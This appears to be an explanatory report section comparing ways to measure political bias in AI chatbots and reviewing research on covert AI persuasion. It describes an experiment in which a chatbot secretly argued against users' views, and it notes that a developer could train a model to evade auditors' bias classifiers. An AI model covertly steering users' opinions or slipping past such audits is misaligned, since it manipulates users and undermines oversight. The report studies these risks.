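Under maximum equal approval, which Stray proposed in 2025, researchers ask people on each side of an issue whether they approve of each answer. They first discard any answer if another has higher approval on one side and no lower approval on the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. The first step is necessary because an answer that nobody approves of also has a gap of zero.

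Stray and colleagues tested this definition with answers from five AI models. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response", and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Answers written for one side averaged about 0.75 among people on that side and below 0.5 among their opponents. Balanced answers, with a short paragraph for each side, averaged 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals, and came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. Grok's ordinary answers also got nearly equal approval, at 0.60 and 0.61, but on 95% of the issues another answer would have raised one side's approval without lowering the other's. Liberals approved of the other four models' ordinary answers more than conservatives did.

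Some drops in approval were much larger than the averages. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. The researchers attribute such drops to people disapproving of any answer that includes the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

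The main objection to the method is false balance, which has a precedent in broadcasting. *AI's Political Architecture* describes the Fairness Doctrine, a US rule from 1949 that required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics objected that such neutrality gives fringe views equal time, and many people believe the rule led broadcasters to avoid controversy, much as a model can score well on neutrality by hedging.

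Stray and colleagues study only questions about values, so they have not tested the method on questions where one side rejects a fact. Stray suggests that people who value accuracy will withhold approval from a sloppy answer, but this would not help if one side considered the accurate answer wrong. Someone also has to decide which groups to include. Stray gives the example of the flat Earth theory, which a model normally need not discuss but perhaps should if the user believes it or a policy depends on it.

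Equal treatment, the standard that paired prompts test, allows a model to write openly partisan text on request, as long as it would write equally good text for the other side.

This standard can also conflict with accuracy. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) discusses experiments in which chatbots argued for election candidates under instructions to stick to facts. Chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims, across countries and models. A grader who compared only depth and fluency could still rate the two sides' arguments as equal. If the model dropped every inaccurate claim, one side's case might be thinner. Testers should grade accuracy separately and check whether the model left out better arguments for the weaker side.

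The federal order on AI purchasing also allows disclosure, in which a developer accepts that a model leans politically and tells users how. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would separate economic from social leanings, list likely sources of bias such as training data, and differ by country.

A label does not remove the slant, and Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that models can influence people who know about their bias. But a label may reduce that influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and found it less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among academic economists, so a warning about bias can also make people less receptive to accurate information.

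The question "Should abortion be legal?" shows how the standards differ:

| Standard | An answer that would pass | An answer that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectability | One whose facts, terms and order are equally typical of both sides | A two-sided answer that uses only one side's terms |
| Maximum equal approval | The two-sided answer with the highest approval that both sides share | A refusal that few people on either side like |
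| Equal treatment | A one-sided case, on request, if the opposite case would be as good | A full case for one side when the other gets a hedged one |
| Disclosure | "Yes", with a notice that the model leans left on abortion | "Yes", without the notice |

A two-sided answer might use "fetus" in one paragraph and "unborn child" in the other. Both sides may approve because each recognises its own language. A classifier that adds up the evidence from both paragraphs may detect no political leaning, but one that gives more weight to the last paragraph could still detect one. Maximum equal approval would allow that remaining signal if readers on both sides did not mind it.

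Equal treatment and disclosure both allow a direct, accurate answer to a factual question such as what causes global warming. Undetectability can penalise that answer, and maximum equal approval might too if enough people on one side reject the fact.

### Whether a hidden slant matters to readers

A slant that only a classifier can find might still change readers' opinions, and a large field experiment gives some evidence on how much.

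Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a custom-built chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, they assigned some participants to a version that argued against those participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and after eight weeks some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

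The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. They moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so that effect could be zero.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But rarity isn't the only reason, because even among people the chatbot did reach, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants also noticed something, since they rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less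 willing to recommend it.

A slant that only a classifier can find would probably be weaker than these arguments in any single answer, but it could affect every answer to a political question. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either positively or even-handedly. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Slanted answers may therefore matter more when people have asked about the subject themselves.

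Small effects can also add up over many users. If a slant moved 1% of 10 million voters, it would change 100,000 votes, and Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. Stray cites an early 2024 experiment in which people talked about politics with chatbots that had not been told to persuade them. The conversations raised their stated intention to vote for Joe Biden by up to two points, more than Donald Trump's popular-vote margin later that year. Most of the models that Stray and colleagues tested lean the same way, which limits how far slants in competing models would cancel out.

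These totals assume that the effect is real, that it lasts until people vote, and that most voters discuss politics with a chatbot. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. That is good evidence against large effects but weak evidence against small ones. Velez and colleagues would have needed more than ten times as many participants to detect a 1-point change reliably.

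Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so Velez and colleagues expect that independent auditors could detect it by comparing answers to the same prompts over time. Such audits would be less useful if the developer had trained the model against the auditors' classifiers.
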